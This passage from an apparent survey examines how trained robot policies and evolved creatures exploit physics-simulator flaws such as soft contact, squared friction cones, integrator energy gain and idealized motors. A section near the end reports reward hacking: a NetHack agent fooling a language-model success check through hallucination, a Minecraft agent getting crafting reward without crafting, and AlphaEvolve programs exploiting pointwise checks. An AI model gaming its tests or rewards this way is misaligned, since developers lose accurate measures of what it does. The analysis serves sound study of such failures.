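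Neither remedy prevents overlap, and a strict cap on correction speed can prolong it. Gray's *Pulley and piston rod contacts different than all other parts* describes a simulation in which the disks, gaskets and gears had a maximum correction speed of zero, so the engine never pushed them out of an overlap. The piston rod's limit was 0.1. It was the only part he saw occasionally fail to attach, so he proposed setting its limit to zero too. That might have made the simulated task more reliable, but only by letting the parts overlap further than real ones could.

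### Legs that pass through each other

The best record of a penetration exploit spreading through many learned skills comes from robot soccer. In the RoboCup 3D simulation league, teams of eleven humanoids play each other. The robots are modeled on the Nao, a real robot about 57 centimeters tall, and the physics engine ODE computes their motion. ODE can simulate collisions between a robot's legs, but with 22 robots on the field these collisions were so frequent that they often crashed the simulator, so the organizers had ODE ignore them.

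MacAlpine, Torabi and colleagues (2019) report in *UT Austin Villa* that many of their team's skills involved a robot's body parts overlapping. The team, which had won the league seven times by then, had used an evolutionary algorithm to tune the joint angles of each kick and each way of standing up. They scored a kick by how far the ball went, with no penalty for overlap. In some of the resulting kicks, one leg passed through the other.

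In 2019 the league started to penalize self-collision. If two parts of a robot overlap by more than 4 centimeters, every joint in the arm or leg involved freezes for one second. The joints then can't freeze again for two seconds, so that the robot can untangle itself. The penalty doesn't prevent overlap, but it made the skills that relied on it stop working properly.

The team played thousands of games to find which skills caused the self-collisions. In 6,000 games, one player collided with itself 1,363 times while getting up from its front and 964 times during one type of kick. About half of the kicks with self-collisions involved an arm. Many of these didn't depend on the overlap, so the researchers could move the arm by hand without changing how the foot met the ball. When two legs overlapped, moving them changed the kick, and the team had to retrain the skill with a large penalty for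 self-collision.

They repaired 35 skills, which cut the average from 10.5 self-collisions per game to 0.14. To measure the effect, they put the old skills back, changed nothing else, and played 1,000 games against each opponent under the new rule. Against the repaired team, the version with the old skills lost by an average of two goals. Against the seventh-placed team, its average winning margin fell from 9.7 goals to 6.5. This is close to an artifact removal test, because the same skills ran again with overlap penalized. But the results also include the effect of freezing a leg, which may be greater than the effect of simply preventing it from passing through the other. Nobody reported trying the old kicks on a physical Nao.

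Skills trained with the rule's 4-centimeter limit could stay just inside it during training but cross it in matches. MacAlpine and colleagues therefore trained some skills with a tighter limit. UT Austin Villa reported only one self-collision in the entire 2019 competition.

The 2025 rules kept all three numbers. RoboCup (2025) also required the referee program to move a player away when three or more robots touched one another, again partly to keep the simulator stable. The organizers planned a kicking contest in MuJoCo that year, if an adapted version was ready in time. Changing the engine would not by itself make the legs solid, because MuJoCo users can also exclude pairs of bodies from collision. MuJoCo's joint limits are as soft as its contacts, so a motor with enough force can push a joint beyond its range.

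### The case for soft contact

Engines have moved toward soft contact despite these problems. MuJoCo's developers argue that hard contact is also an approximation. All materials deform, and designers often make feet and fingertips soft on purpose. When a rubber foot leaves the floor, it keeps pressing on the floor while separating from it, because the rubber is regaining its shape. The strict hard model forbids pressing and separating at the same time. MuJoCo leaves out other aspects of real softness. Its simulated surfaces always recover fully before the next touch, so pressing twice in quick succession produces the same response both times.

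Soft contact also makes computation easier. MuJoCo's version of the problem is convex, so it has a single best solution and the solver can't get stuck at a worse one. For typical robots, ten iterations of a standard method come close enough for practical purposes. Training needs millions of simulation steps, so faster steps let the policy practice more in the same time. The forces change gradually as bodies move, which helps methods that improve a policy by following gradients. Engineers can also work backward from recorded motion to the contact forces. This is impossible with hard contact, because a robot pushing on a rigid wall stays still however hard it pushes.

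Some of these artifacts are intentional and useful. MuJoCo lets users make contacts act from a distance early in an optimization, so the optimizer has some information about how to move an object before the hand reaches it. The user then reduces the effect until the final solution is physically realistic. This works only if the last stage removes the artifact and the policy then trains long enough to stop relying on it.

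Results on hardware also support simplified contact. Tang and colleagues' arm assembled real parts after training in a simulator that let bodies overlap, and Aljalbout and colleagues credit fast parallel simulation with much of the recent progress in walking robots. How soft the contact is matters more than whether it is soft at all. Two millimeters of overlap may be a fair model of a rubber foot under load, but it changes the task for a steel peg with half a millimeter of clearance.

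Engineers can reduce the error by measuring how much the real material deforms and setting the contact to match. Stiffer settings used to require shorter time steps to stay stable. In September 2026 MuJoCo introduced an integrator that keeps stiff springs stable at any time step, though its developers still describe it as subject to change. It should reduce the computation needed to simulate realistic stiffness, but engineers still have to choose the stiffness values, and a policy will train on those values even if they are wrong.

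## Friction that real surfaces do not provide

A physics engine also has to compute how strongly touching surfaces grip each other, and its shortcuts can give a robot more grip than a real floor would. Most engines start from Coulomb's law of dry friction. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, divide a contact into three cases:

- If the surfaces separate, there is no force between them.
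- If they stick, friction supplies whatever sideways force f_T keeps them from sliding, up to the limit set by the friction cone, |f_T| ≤ μf_N, where μ is the friction coefficient and f_N the normal force.
- If they slide, friction stays at the limit and points against the motion.

The friction law is awkward to compute. The sideways friction force on a foot at rest can take any value up to the limit, but at the slightest slip it jumps to the limit. The engine needs the foot's speed to determine which case applies, but that speed depends on the force. Many engines therefore use a simpler law, and the policy trains under that one.

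### The diagonal push

Seen from above, the sideways forces that Coulomb's law allows fill a circle with radius μf_N. A common shortcut replaces the circle with a square, so that the friction cone becomes a pyramid. Wu, Guo and Liu (2022), in *Learning Diverse and Physically Feasible Dexterous Grasps*, use this shortcut to plan how a robot hand should hold an object. They choose two perpendicular directions at each contact and limit the force along each separately:

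|f₁| ≤ μf_N and |f₂| ≤ μf_N.

Suppose a foot presses on the floor with 100 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.6. Coulomb's law allows up to 60 newtons of friction in any direction. A simulator that approximates this limit with a square allows 60 newtons along each of two perpendicular axes, so friction along the diagonal can reach √(60² + 60²), or about 85 newtons, which is 41% more than the law allows. A real robot on this surface would start to slide on a slope of 31 degrees, while the simulated one could stand on a slope of 40 degrees if the slope ran along the square's diagonal.

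Training that rewards steep climbs or hard acceleration would favor policies that push diagonally. How easily a policy can learn this depends on how the engine orients the square. If the square turns with the robot, one stance always gets the extra grip. If the square stays fixed to the floor, the policy needs to sense the robot's heading, or the robot must always start facing the same way.

The square also distorts sliding. Friction opposes sliding as strongly as the limits allow, so on a square the force lies at a corner for almost every direction of travel. If a foot slides 10 degrees away from one of the two directions, the force points 35 degrees away from straight back, and its sideways part is about 0.8μf_N. Le Lidec and colleagues launched a simulated cube straight ahead, and it veered to one side. A curved path doesn't always indicate an artifact, though. *Irrotational Contact Fields*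 (2023) cites experiments that confirmed a similar sideways push on real surfaces whose friction depends on direction.

Some engines instead put the corners of the square on the circle, and *FESD-J* (2023) describes a version of this. Diagonal grip is then 29% too low, so a policy would do better to push along the two main directions. Polygons with more sides reduce the error but take longer to compute. An octagon drawn around the circle overstates grip by at most 8%. The engine *Dojo* (2022) uses the round cone.

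ODE offers an even cruder option, according to *Reinforcement Learning-Based Model Matching in COBRA, a Slithering Snake Robot* (2024). The user sets a maximum friction force that stays the same however hard the surfaces press together. With a maximum of 60 newtons, a foot that presses down with only 10 newtons can get 60 newtons of grip, ten times what a friction coefficient of 0.6 would allow. A policy could then move the robot with feet that barely touch the ground.

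### Creeping, slipping and rolling

Engines can also avoid the jump at zero speed by letting friction grow gradually with sliding speed. Suppose friction reaches its full value at 1 centimeter per second. A box on a 20-degree slope, again with a coefficient of 0.6, needs about 61% of full friction to hold it up, so it creeps downhill at 6 millimeters per second, or 36 centimeters per minute, while a real box would stay still.

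Creep often makes a task harder, for instance when an object slowly slips out of a robot's grasp, but it can also help a policy. A loaded foot that slides forward at 1 millimeter per second meets only a tenth of the friction it would on a real floor, and it can then get full grip by pushing back faster.

MuJoCo softens contacts sideways as well as vertically. Le Lidec and colleagues added sideways softness to the feet of Solo-12, a simulated four-legged robot, and pushed it as it stood. Its feet oscillated slightly instead of staying still. They argue that MuJoCo's version of this softness has no physical purpose and only makes the computation easier.

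Some engines also simplify friction by using one coefficient for both sticking and sliding. On many real surfaces, starting a slide takes more force than continuing it. If the true values are 0.6 for sticking and 0.4 for sliding and the engine uses 0.6 for both, a slipping foot gets 50% more friction than it should, and a policy may learn to rely on recovering from slips. *SKATER* (2026), which trains a humanoid to roller-skate, varies the two coefficients over separate ranges, 0.1 to 0.8 for sticking and 0.1 to 0.4 for sliding.

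Simple contact models also leave out torsional friction, which resists twisting on the spot, and rolling friction, which slows a rolling object. Without torsional friction, an object held between two fingertips swings too freely, which usually makes the task harder. Missing rolling friction can make a task easier, because a policy could learn to tap a ball toward a distant goal and wait. With rolling resistance equal to 1% of its weight, a solid ball that starts at 1 meter per second stops after about 7 meters, while a simulated ball without rolling resistance rolls until it hits something.

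### Wrong coefficients and wrong laws

A physics engine can use the right friction law with the wrong coefficient. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compares two walking policies on a real legged robot, one trained with a fixed coefficient of 1.0 and the other with coefficients from 0.6 to 1.0. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten forward walks with the first policy and in none of ten with the second. It slipped with both policies when walking backward. The evidence is weak, since all three falls would occur with the first policy about one time in ten even if both were equally likely to fall. The first policy did worse on a slippery floor because it had not trained on one, but nothing suggests that it had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator.

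Domain randomization suits errors in the friction coefficient. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, gave each simulated robot its own coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25. But randomizing the coefficient doesn't correct a friction law of the wrong form. If an engine with the square limit used the same range, the effective coefficient for a diagonal push would run from 0.71 to 1.77, always 41% too high, so a policy would still gain by pushing diagonally.

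A developer who knows about the error can partly compensate for it by lowering the range of friction coefficients used in training. Training with coefficients down to 0.35 would prepare the policy for a real floor of 0.5, because at 0.35 even a diagonal push gets no more grip than the real floor provides. But the policy would then be too cautious in other directions. Lowering the range also can't add an effect that the model lacks, such as rolling friction.

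*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines static friction in a robot's joints rather than under its feet. Real joints resist starting to move. A policy trained with domain randomization but without this resistance did best of three methods in a second simulator, Webots. On the real robot, it walked backward on flat ground but fell when walking forward. These results don't show whether the policy had exploited the missing friction in training or was merely unprepared for friction in the real joints.

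A policy trained with the wrong friction can still be useful. Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, observed that policies from simulation often get the overall motion right but details such as friction wrong. They kept the simulated motion as a target and trained a neural network to find commands that would reproduce it on the real robot. This can work only if the real robot can make the motion, so it wouldn't help a policy whose motion needs 85 newtons of grip on a floor that supplies 60.

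### Feet that skate or vibrate

Friction errors matter most when a robot's feet slide. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated the Solo-12 robot under several contact models, using a motion-planning controller rather than a learned policy. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the robot walked at nearly the same speed under every model. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds differed clearly. They did not test a physical robot, so the results show only where the models disagree. Still, the results suggest that a policy can avoid many friction errors by planting its feet rather than sliding them.

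The contact model in MuJoCo and in Drake, another robotics simulator, adds an error that appears only in sliding. A sliding foot floats above the floor at a height of

d = hμv,

where h is the time step and v the sliding speed. At 2 meters per second, with a coefficient of 0.6 and a time step of 2 milliseconds, that is 2.4 millimeters. Le Lidec and colleagues note that roboticists still disagree about whether this matters in practice.

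The jittering Open Ant is the clearest exploit of this kind with a hardware result. Changing the settings for contact softness and damping fixed it, so the fault lay in how the physics engine handled fast contacts and not simply in a friction coefficient that was too high.

Idealized joints can also encourage vibration. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) warns that when a simulation leaves out joint friction and the robot's flexibility, policies can exploit this by learning to change their commands very quickly. This works well in simulation but can make a real robot oscillate. The researchers added a penalty for commanding positions that the robot couldn't follow. *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* (2019) reports a different precaution, giving the policy a ready-made gait to adjust. At slow walking speeds, all the policies tried on the real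 robot worked, with gaits similar to the simulated ones. Neither paper isolates the effect of friction.

Skating can also be the intended behavior. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports that uneven ground and varying friction disturbed its policy more than they disturb ordinary walking, because the wheels stay on the ground and errors build up instead of ending with each step. The policy still skated on the real robot despite the mismatch with simulation, and at higher speeds it used less energy than walking.

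### Grip in robot hands

Excess friction can teach a robot hand to squeeze too lightly. To hold a 100-gram object between two fingers, each finger has to press with at least

f_N = mg/(2μ),

which is about 0.5 newtons at a coefficient of 1.0 and 1 newton at 0.5. If the reward penalizes effort, a policy trained at 1.0 may learn to press only slightly harder than 0.5 newtons, and the real hand will drop the object if the true coefficient is 0.5.

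*ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues, 2026) reports problems with a robot hand that partly fit this description. The policies trained in simulation with varied object properties, motor settings and noise. On the real hand, they succeeded in 7 of 50 attempts to flip a box or a phone, and turned a screwdriver through 26% of a full rotation on average. The fingers sometimes let go at the wrong time, touched the wrong place, or pressed too weakly to keep the screwdriver steady.

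A policy trained with too much simulated friction would learn to press too weakly, but misplaced fingers and badly timed releases could have other causes. The policies also had no touch sensing, so they couldn't detect when an object began to slip. Li and colleagues had a person correct individual fingers on the real hand, then trained new policies that also received fingertip forces. These succeeded in 43 of 50 flips and reached 95% of a full rotation. The original policies clearly suffered from contact errors, but no test showed that their success in simulation depended on too much friction.

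### Soft robots that learned to crawl

*Soft Robots Learn to Crawl* (Schaff, Sedal and Walter, 2022) optimized a robot's body along with its policy. Each robot was a disk with three to six soft legs that bent when inflated. The legs could go in eight positions and connect to any of three pressure regulators, which allowed 6,972 distinct designs. The search gradually concentrated on the designs that crawled farthest in 20 simulated seconds. The policy had no sensors, so it couldn't react when a leg slipped.

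Schaff and colleagues built the five best designs and an expert-designed four-legged robot, and tested each five times. The best design crawled 2.3 times as far as the experts' robot. It and the fourth-ranked design came within about a centimeter of their simulated distances, but the other three fell well short. Those three began each step by inflating their back legs while their front legs held them in place. The front legs hardly slipped in simulation, but they gripped the real surface less, so the robots slid backward and lost distance. The researchers concluded that errors in the transition between sticking and slipping affected transfer more than any other modeling error.

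The experts' robot, by contrast, did worse in simulation than in reality. So the friction error helped some designs and hurt others, and the search selected designs by their simulated scores. This may explain why three of the five winners fell short on hardware, although six robots are too few to establish a pattern. Those three designs relied on front-leg grip that the real surface didn't provide, so it is plausible that they exploited the friction error, but Schaff and colleagues report no test with the artifact removed that would confirm it.

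The best design also used friction in an unusual way, and this worked on hardware. The robot rolled to one side so that its front leg could slip forward, and it slid back only 0.7 centimeters per step, compared with 1.2 centimeters for the experts' robot. Schaff and colleagues credit the smaller contact area. But their simulation used Coulomb friction, in which contact area alone doesn't affect friction, so the simulated robot probably benefited from taking weight off the leg.

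### The marble maze

*Sim-to-Real Transfer Learning using Robustified Controllers in Robotic Tasks involving Complex Dynamics* (van Baar, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that tilts a round maze to roll a marble through four gates to the center. The policy used camera images to tilt the maze 1 degree at a time. The researchers adjusted friction and damping in MuJoCo until the simulated marble rolled back and forth like the real one. They trained an ordinary policy with these fixed values and a "robustified" one with varied friction, damping, marble mass and camera delay.

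Both policies learned to solve the simulated maze every time, then continued training on the real one at 4.3 steps per second. The robustified policy needed about 55,000 more steps, or roughly 3.6 hours, to succeed almost every time. The ordinary policy still succeeded only about 90% of the time after some 220,000 steps, or roughly 14 hours. A policy that trained only on the real maze needed about 3.5 million steps, or more than nine days.

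The varied training clearly helped, but it changed so many properties at once that the gain can't be credited to friction alone. There is also no sign that the ordinary policy had exploited the simulator. It learned the real maze in far fewer steps than a policy starting from scratch, which means that much of what it had learned in simulation was still useful.

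## Energy gains and numerical errors

Penetration and friction errors occur only when two bodies touch, but the integrator, which moves the simulation forward by one time step, can add energy to a body that touches nothing. A real robot's energy has to come from its motors or from outside, so a policy that exploits integration errors will move the simulated robot faster than its motors could.

### How a time step adds energy

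The standard example is a weight on a spring without friction. Let x be its distance from the rest position and v its speed. The spring accelerates it by −ω²x, where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. In reality its energy per kilogram, E = ½(v² + ω²x²), never changes. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, computes the new position and speed entirely from the old ones:

x_new = x + hv, v_new = v − hω²x,

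where h is the time step. The new energy is then

E_new = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + (ωh)²)E.

The two terms in xv cancel, and the remaining squared terms are never negative, so every step adds energy wherever the weight is in its swing. On a plot of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle, while each Euler step follows a tangent and ends slightly outside the circle.

With five swings per second and a time step of 2 milliseconds, ωh is 0.063, so each step adds only 0.4%. But a second contains 500 steps, and (1 + 0.063²)⁵⁰⁰ is about 7. Faster oscillations gain far more:

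| Swings per second | Energy after one second, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 2,500 |

An engineer who watches slow movements may notice nothing wrong. Even with half the time step, energy in the five-swing example still grows by a factor of 2.7. Damping can hide the error completely. If ζ is the damping ratio (1 for a spring that returns without overshooting), energy grows only when ωh is greater than 2ζ. In the five-swing example, a damping ratio of just over 3% stops the growth. The error therefore adds energy mainly to fast, lightly damped movements.

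### Semi-implicit integration

Many physics engines avoid most of this with a small change. They update the speed first and then use the new speed to update the position:

v_new = v − hω²x, x_new = x + hv_new.

This semi-implicit method exactly conserves a quantity close to the energy, v² + ω²x² − hω²xv. The last term is small when ωh is small, so the true energy varies only slightly around a fixed level. In the five-swing example it stays within about 3% of that level, however long the simulation runs. The energy stays bounded only while ωh is below 2, which at a time step of 2 milliseconds means fewer than 159 swings per second. At higher frequencies the motion grows without limit.

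Fully implicit Euler, which computes both updates from the new values, has the opposite error and divides the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step. The same spring would lose six sevenths of its energy in a second. Lost energy usually makes a task harder, but it could help a policy that has to balance, because the simulator would damp wobbles that a real robot would have to correct.

More elaborate methods simulate smooth motion much more accurately. Classic fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which evaluates the forces four times per step, would lose less than a millionth of the spring's energy in a second. Aljalbout and colleagues write that smaller steps and higher-order methods generally bring the simulation closer to reality but take more computing time. Higher-order methods lose much of their advantage when a foot hits the floor, because their accuracy depends on forces changing smoothly.

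Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, list integrators swapped to increase speed among the faults that training simulators can contain. They also encountered integrator drift in Acrobot, a standard two-link pendulum benchmark. They tested simulators, not policies, so this doesn't show that any policy had used the drift.

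### Where energy still gets in

A semi-implicit engine can still gain energy from forces that it computes separately from the integrator. Joint controllers are a common source. Many apply the torque

τ = k_p(q_target − q) − k_d·q′,

where q is the joint's angle, q′ its speed, and k_p and k_d are fixed gains. The second term should act as a brake. If the engine computes it from the old speed, the brake alone changes the speed to

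q′_new = (1 − hk_d/I)q′,

where I is the moment of inertia of the part that moves. For a light foot with an I of 0.001 kilogram-square-meters, a k_d of 1.2 and a time step of 2 milliseconds, the factor is −1.4. The foot reverses direction at every step and moves 40% faster each time, so the brake nearly doubles its energy. Torque limits eventually stop the growth, but they can leave the foot buzzing. Computing the brake from the new speed avoids the problem, because the factor becomes 1/(1 + hk_d/I), which is always between 0 and 1. A policy that can choose its own gains might otherwise learn to pick unstable ones.

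Bounces can also add energy. A ball dropped from 1 meter hits the floor at 4.4 meters per second, so it may be almost 9 millimeters deep before the engine detects the contact. If the engine then moves the ball back to the surface and reverses its velocity, the lift adds energy, and the ball can rise almost 1% higher than it started. Most simulated materials lose more energy than that in a bounce, so the error matters mainly for very elastic ones. Engines usually add more energy through the speed they give overlapping bodies to separate them, as with the sunken foot that hopped.

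A policy can also gain energy from a solver that stops early. The forces that hold a joint together should do no net work, because the two sides of the joint move together. Suppose a joint carries 500 newtons and the solver leaves its two sides moving apart at 1 centimeter per second. The joint then supplies or absorbs 500 × 0.01 = 5 watts, depending on whether the force acts with or against that motion. A posture that keeps the error adding energy would give the robot a small extra source of power.

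### Free speed as reward

A search can find such errors without being designed to look for them. Suppose a random change makes a simulated limb twitch, and the integrator turns the twitch into a little extra speed. The controller scores slightly better, so training favors it, and some of the next variations twitch faster and gain more speed. Because the Euler error grows smoothly with frequency, training can exploit it through a series of small improvements.

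Karl Sims's 1994 experiments with evolved block creatures illustrate how many chances a search has to find a glitch. He typically kept 300 creatures at a time, let the best fifth survive, and ran 50 to 100 generations, which allows up to 30,000 trials. In the longest runs, a glitch that appeared in one trial in 10,000 would turn up about three times by chance alone, and selection would favor it after its first appearance.

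Sims rewarded his swimmers for speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, his simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. The swimmers described earlier, which twitched small body parts, exploited the integration errors that fast motion produced. The spring calculation explains why small, quick parts would gain the most from these errors, although Lehman and colleagues give no speeds and do not say which form of Euler's method Sims used.

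The jumping creatures exploited a different bug, an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when corners of two of their body parts touched in a certain way. According to a later account of the same project, other creatures developed paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because of a mistake in how the simulator handled momentum. A real body can't propel itself this way in empty space, because the paddle and the body exert equal and opposite forces on each other.

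Sims's published system used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method that estimated its own error and adjusted the time step. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding, and thought this was an amusing but impractical way to debug a simulator. He calls the outtakes "bloopers" on *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a web page about the project.

### A body that chose its own time step

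Lehman and colleagues describe a problem that arose when Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, the simulator estimated how small a time step each robot needed. It assumed that robots with more cells were less stable, so it used shorter steps for them and longer steps for robots with few cells.

The robot's body determined the simulator's time step, and evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, which made the steps long. Their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected the overlap, and the force that pushed them out added energy that had no physical source. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. The overlap error was ordinary, but the search could make it larger by changing the body. A fixed time step would have prevented the search from enlarging the error this way.

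The researchers fixed the problem by increasing the damping at ground contact, raising the minimum size of a robot, and adjusting the time-step calculation to reduce penetration. They made these changes together, so the account doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### A force too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. In his simulation, each aircraft's hook caught a cable attached to two drums, and the software controlled the pressure on the drums. The software had to stop the aircraft quickly without straining the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

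Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulation. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, explain that the winning controllers produced forces too large for the program to store. The stored number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes treated an enormous force as zero. This counted as no strain and earned a perfect score. The same command would have been disastrous on a real carrier.

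An unsigned 16-bit integer, for example, can go up to 65,535, and adding 1 returns it to 0. The anecdote appears under a heading about floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers that get too large become infinite rather than returning to zero, so the exact mechanism remains unclear.

A force just below the limit would score terribly, while one just above it would score almost perfectly, so a search could not find this error by gradually improving its score. A population of random controllers probably included some that braked extremely hard, which would explain why the exploit appeared so early.

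### What happened after the fixes

Other bugs in the collection let simulated bodies ignore obstacles. During the development of NERO, a video game whose robots evolve while people play, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and carried them up vertical walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

Fixing one error can also expose another. The search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put every atom at the same point, so the physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next search found arrangements that scored excellently but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

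In all these cases, the evidence about the artifact is better than the evidence about the policy. The researchers usually identified the bug and saw different behavior evolve after they fixed it. Lehman and colleagues report no case here in which someone measured the old creature's score in the corrected engine, and no hardware tests of these exploits. Almost all the cases are simulation-only, and the researchers usually fixed the program long before anyone built a robot. Often nobody planned to build one, since Sims was making computer graphics and the NERO robots were game characters.

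### Stronger optimizers and automated agents

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a sequel to the digital evolution collection, presents 26 stories from across machine learning. Its clearest physics-engine case is from 2019, when OpenAI researchers reported training two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The engine setup let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't on the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to put ramps out of the seekers' reach by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall. The agents were simple simulated figures, so there was no physical robot on which to test these behaviors.

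Dharna and colleagues conclude that constraints become less reliable as optimizers become more capable. Their best evidence comes from the dungeon game NetHack, where they trained an agent with a reward based partly on a language model's judgment of progress. The agent was credited with reaching a character called the Oracle in 40% of games, but it had eaten a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms hadn't found this trick, and the researchers speculated that the new one explored further. The flaw was in the game's success check, so the example provides little evidence about physics bugs.

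More skill can lead a search to an exploit, but it can also make the intended solution easier to reach. In another of their stories, a Minecraft agent trained on a wide range of human play learned to trigger the reward for crafting an item without making it. A version trained only on the first minutes of human games didn't, possibly because it could already craft properly.

Automated reward design gives the optimizer more freedom because a language model also writes the reward function. *Eureka*, one such system, tests 16 candidate rewards per round. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of tasks in 29 simulated environments. But one reward that it found in simulation alone, without randomization or a safety instruction, resulted in a walking speed of 0.0 meters per second on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree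 Go1. This is a clear failure to transfer, but it isn't evidence of a physics-engine exploit, since ordinary model error or overworked motors could have the same result.

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, now also design controllers. *ControlHarbor* (2026) grades their controllers on random seeds that the agents never see and under physical perturbations. Unseen seeds penalize a controller tuned to one favorable start, but a controller can still exploit an integrator that adds energy, because the error occurs on every seed.

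The closest recent parallel is in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes work with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. Some programs exploited checks that tested only separate points for a condition meant to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive. A physics engine that checks for contact only once per time step has the same weakness.

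Stronger optimizers probably find more simulator errors, because they try more behaviors and refine them further. Coding agents might also find errors by reading an engine's source code. But nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would run weaker and stronger optimizers in the same flawed engine and count the exploits each one finds.

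## Idealized motors, delays and timing

A simulator can compute motion, contact and friction correctly but still give the robot physically impossible motors. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the usual simulated motor as a perfect torque source, which delivers whatever torque the policy requests. A policy can therefore succeed in simulation by requesting torque that the real motors cannot supply.

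### What an ideal motor adds

A spinning motor generates a voltage of its own that opposes the battery. The faster it spins, the less torque it can produce. For an idealized direct-current motor, the limit falls in a straight line:

τ_max = τ_stall(1 − ω/ω₀),

where τ_stall is the torque at standstill, ω is the speed, and ω₀ is the speed at which no torque is left. Power is torque times speed, so it peaks at half of ω₀, where it equals τ_stall·ω₀/4. Many simulators use only a fixed torque limit and a fixed speed limit. If a developer sets these to τ_stall and ω₀, the simulated motor can give full torque at full speed, or four times the real motor's peak power. That is a large bonus for a policy that jumps or sprints.

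Simple motor models usually leave out other limits too:

- **Response time.** Suppose a policy reverses its command every 10 milliseconds and the motor has a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The real torque gets to only 46% of the commanded value before each reversal, while the ideal motor delivers all of it.
- **Backlash and flexibility.** Gears have some play, so a reversing motor has to cross a small gap before it pushes the joint again. Links and drive parts also bend, and rapid commands can set them vibrating.
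- **Battery voltage.** The voltage drops under heavy load, and the available torque drops with it. Aljalbout and colleagues note that the drop also depends on the battery's temperature and age, which is one reason simulators rarely include it.
- **Heat.** Torque is roughly proportional to current, and heating to the square of current. Holding twice the torque therefore produces four times the heat, but a simulated motor can hold its maximum forever.

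Controller response time can matter even in slow tasks. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained as if the arm reached every commanded speed exactly within one step. The policy's success rate fell by 20 to 25 percentage points with controllers that need time to respond, and changing the controller's gain made little difference.

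### A clock that waits for the policy

In the simplest training loop, simulated time stops while the policy computes. The physics engine sends the policy the current state and advances only after it has received and applied a command. Sensing, computing and acting therefore take no simulated time, and every time step is exactly the same length.

Real robots have delays and irregular timing. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, measured delays on the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the microcontroller that ran the motor control loop and 15 to 19 milliseconds for the separate computer that ran the policy. The computer's rate also varied between about 150 and 200 cycles per second.

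A delay of this size can reverse the effect of a command. A correction that repeats f times per second and arrives T seconds late lags by 360° × f × T. With 10 repetitions per second and a 20-millisecond delay, the lag is 72°, or a fifth of a cycle.

Suppose a joint wobbles at that rate by 0.1 radians to either side, and the policy responds with a torque of

τ = −20x − 0.5v,

where x is the joint's displacement in radians, v its speed in radians per second, and τ is in newton-meters. Without delay, the first term acts as a spring, which returns all the energy it takes, and the second term acts as a brake, which removes about 10 watts. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, the brake removes only about 3 watts. The spring now pushes partly in the direction of motion and adds about 6 watts. The command that stopped the wobble in simulation therefore feeds it with about 3 watts on hardware. The same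 delayed command still damps wobbles slower than about 6 per second, so a robot may stand quietly until something disturbs it quickly.

A simulated contact begins on a time step, so a policy that acts on every step can detect a landing and stiffen the leg almost immediately. A real foot lands between two sensor readings, so the robot detects the landing later. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, a robot descending at 1 meter per second sinks another 2 centimeters before the leg responds.

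### A hopping leg with adjustable stiffness

*Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* describes policies that could exploit idealized motors, delays and timing. They controlled a two-joint hopping leg, 32 centimeters tall when stretched, by choosing a target position and a stiffness for each joint. In simulation, the best policy cut its stiffness to the minimum just before landing, then raised it sharply to brake and push off. It did this without a contact sensor, on ground whose height varied by up to 5 centimeters either way.

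The same torque can come from a nearby target with high stiffness or a distant target with low stiffness. An ideal motor gives a policy no reason to prefer either, and no reason to change its commands smoothly. The researchers saw abrupt commands cause oscillations in early hardware tests. Their penalty for positions that the leg couldn't follow was the reward term

r = −k‖q_des(t) − q(t+1)‖²,

where q_des(t) is the commanded position, q(t+1) the position one step later, and k a constant. The term costs nothing if the joint reaches its target by the next step. A penalty on distance from the current position would instead have encouraged the leg to stay still.

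The best policies trained with this term hopped about as well in simulation as those trained without it, so hopping didn't require the unreachable targets that the ideal motors allowed. But this isn't an artifact removal test, because the researchers retrained the policies instead of running the old ones with realistic motors.

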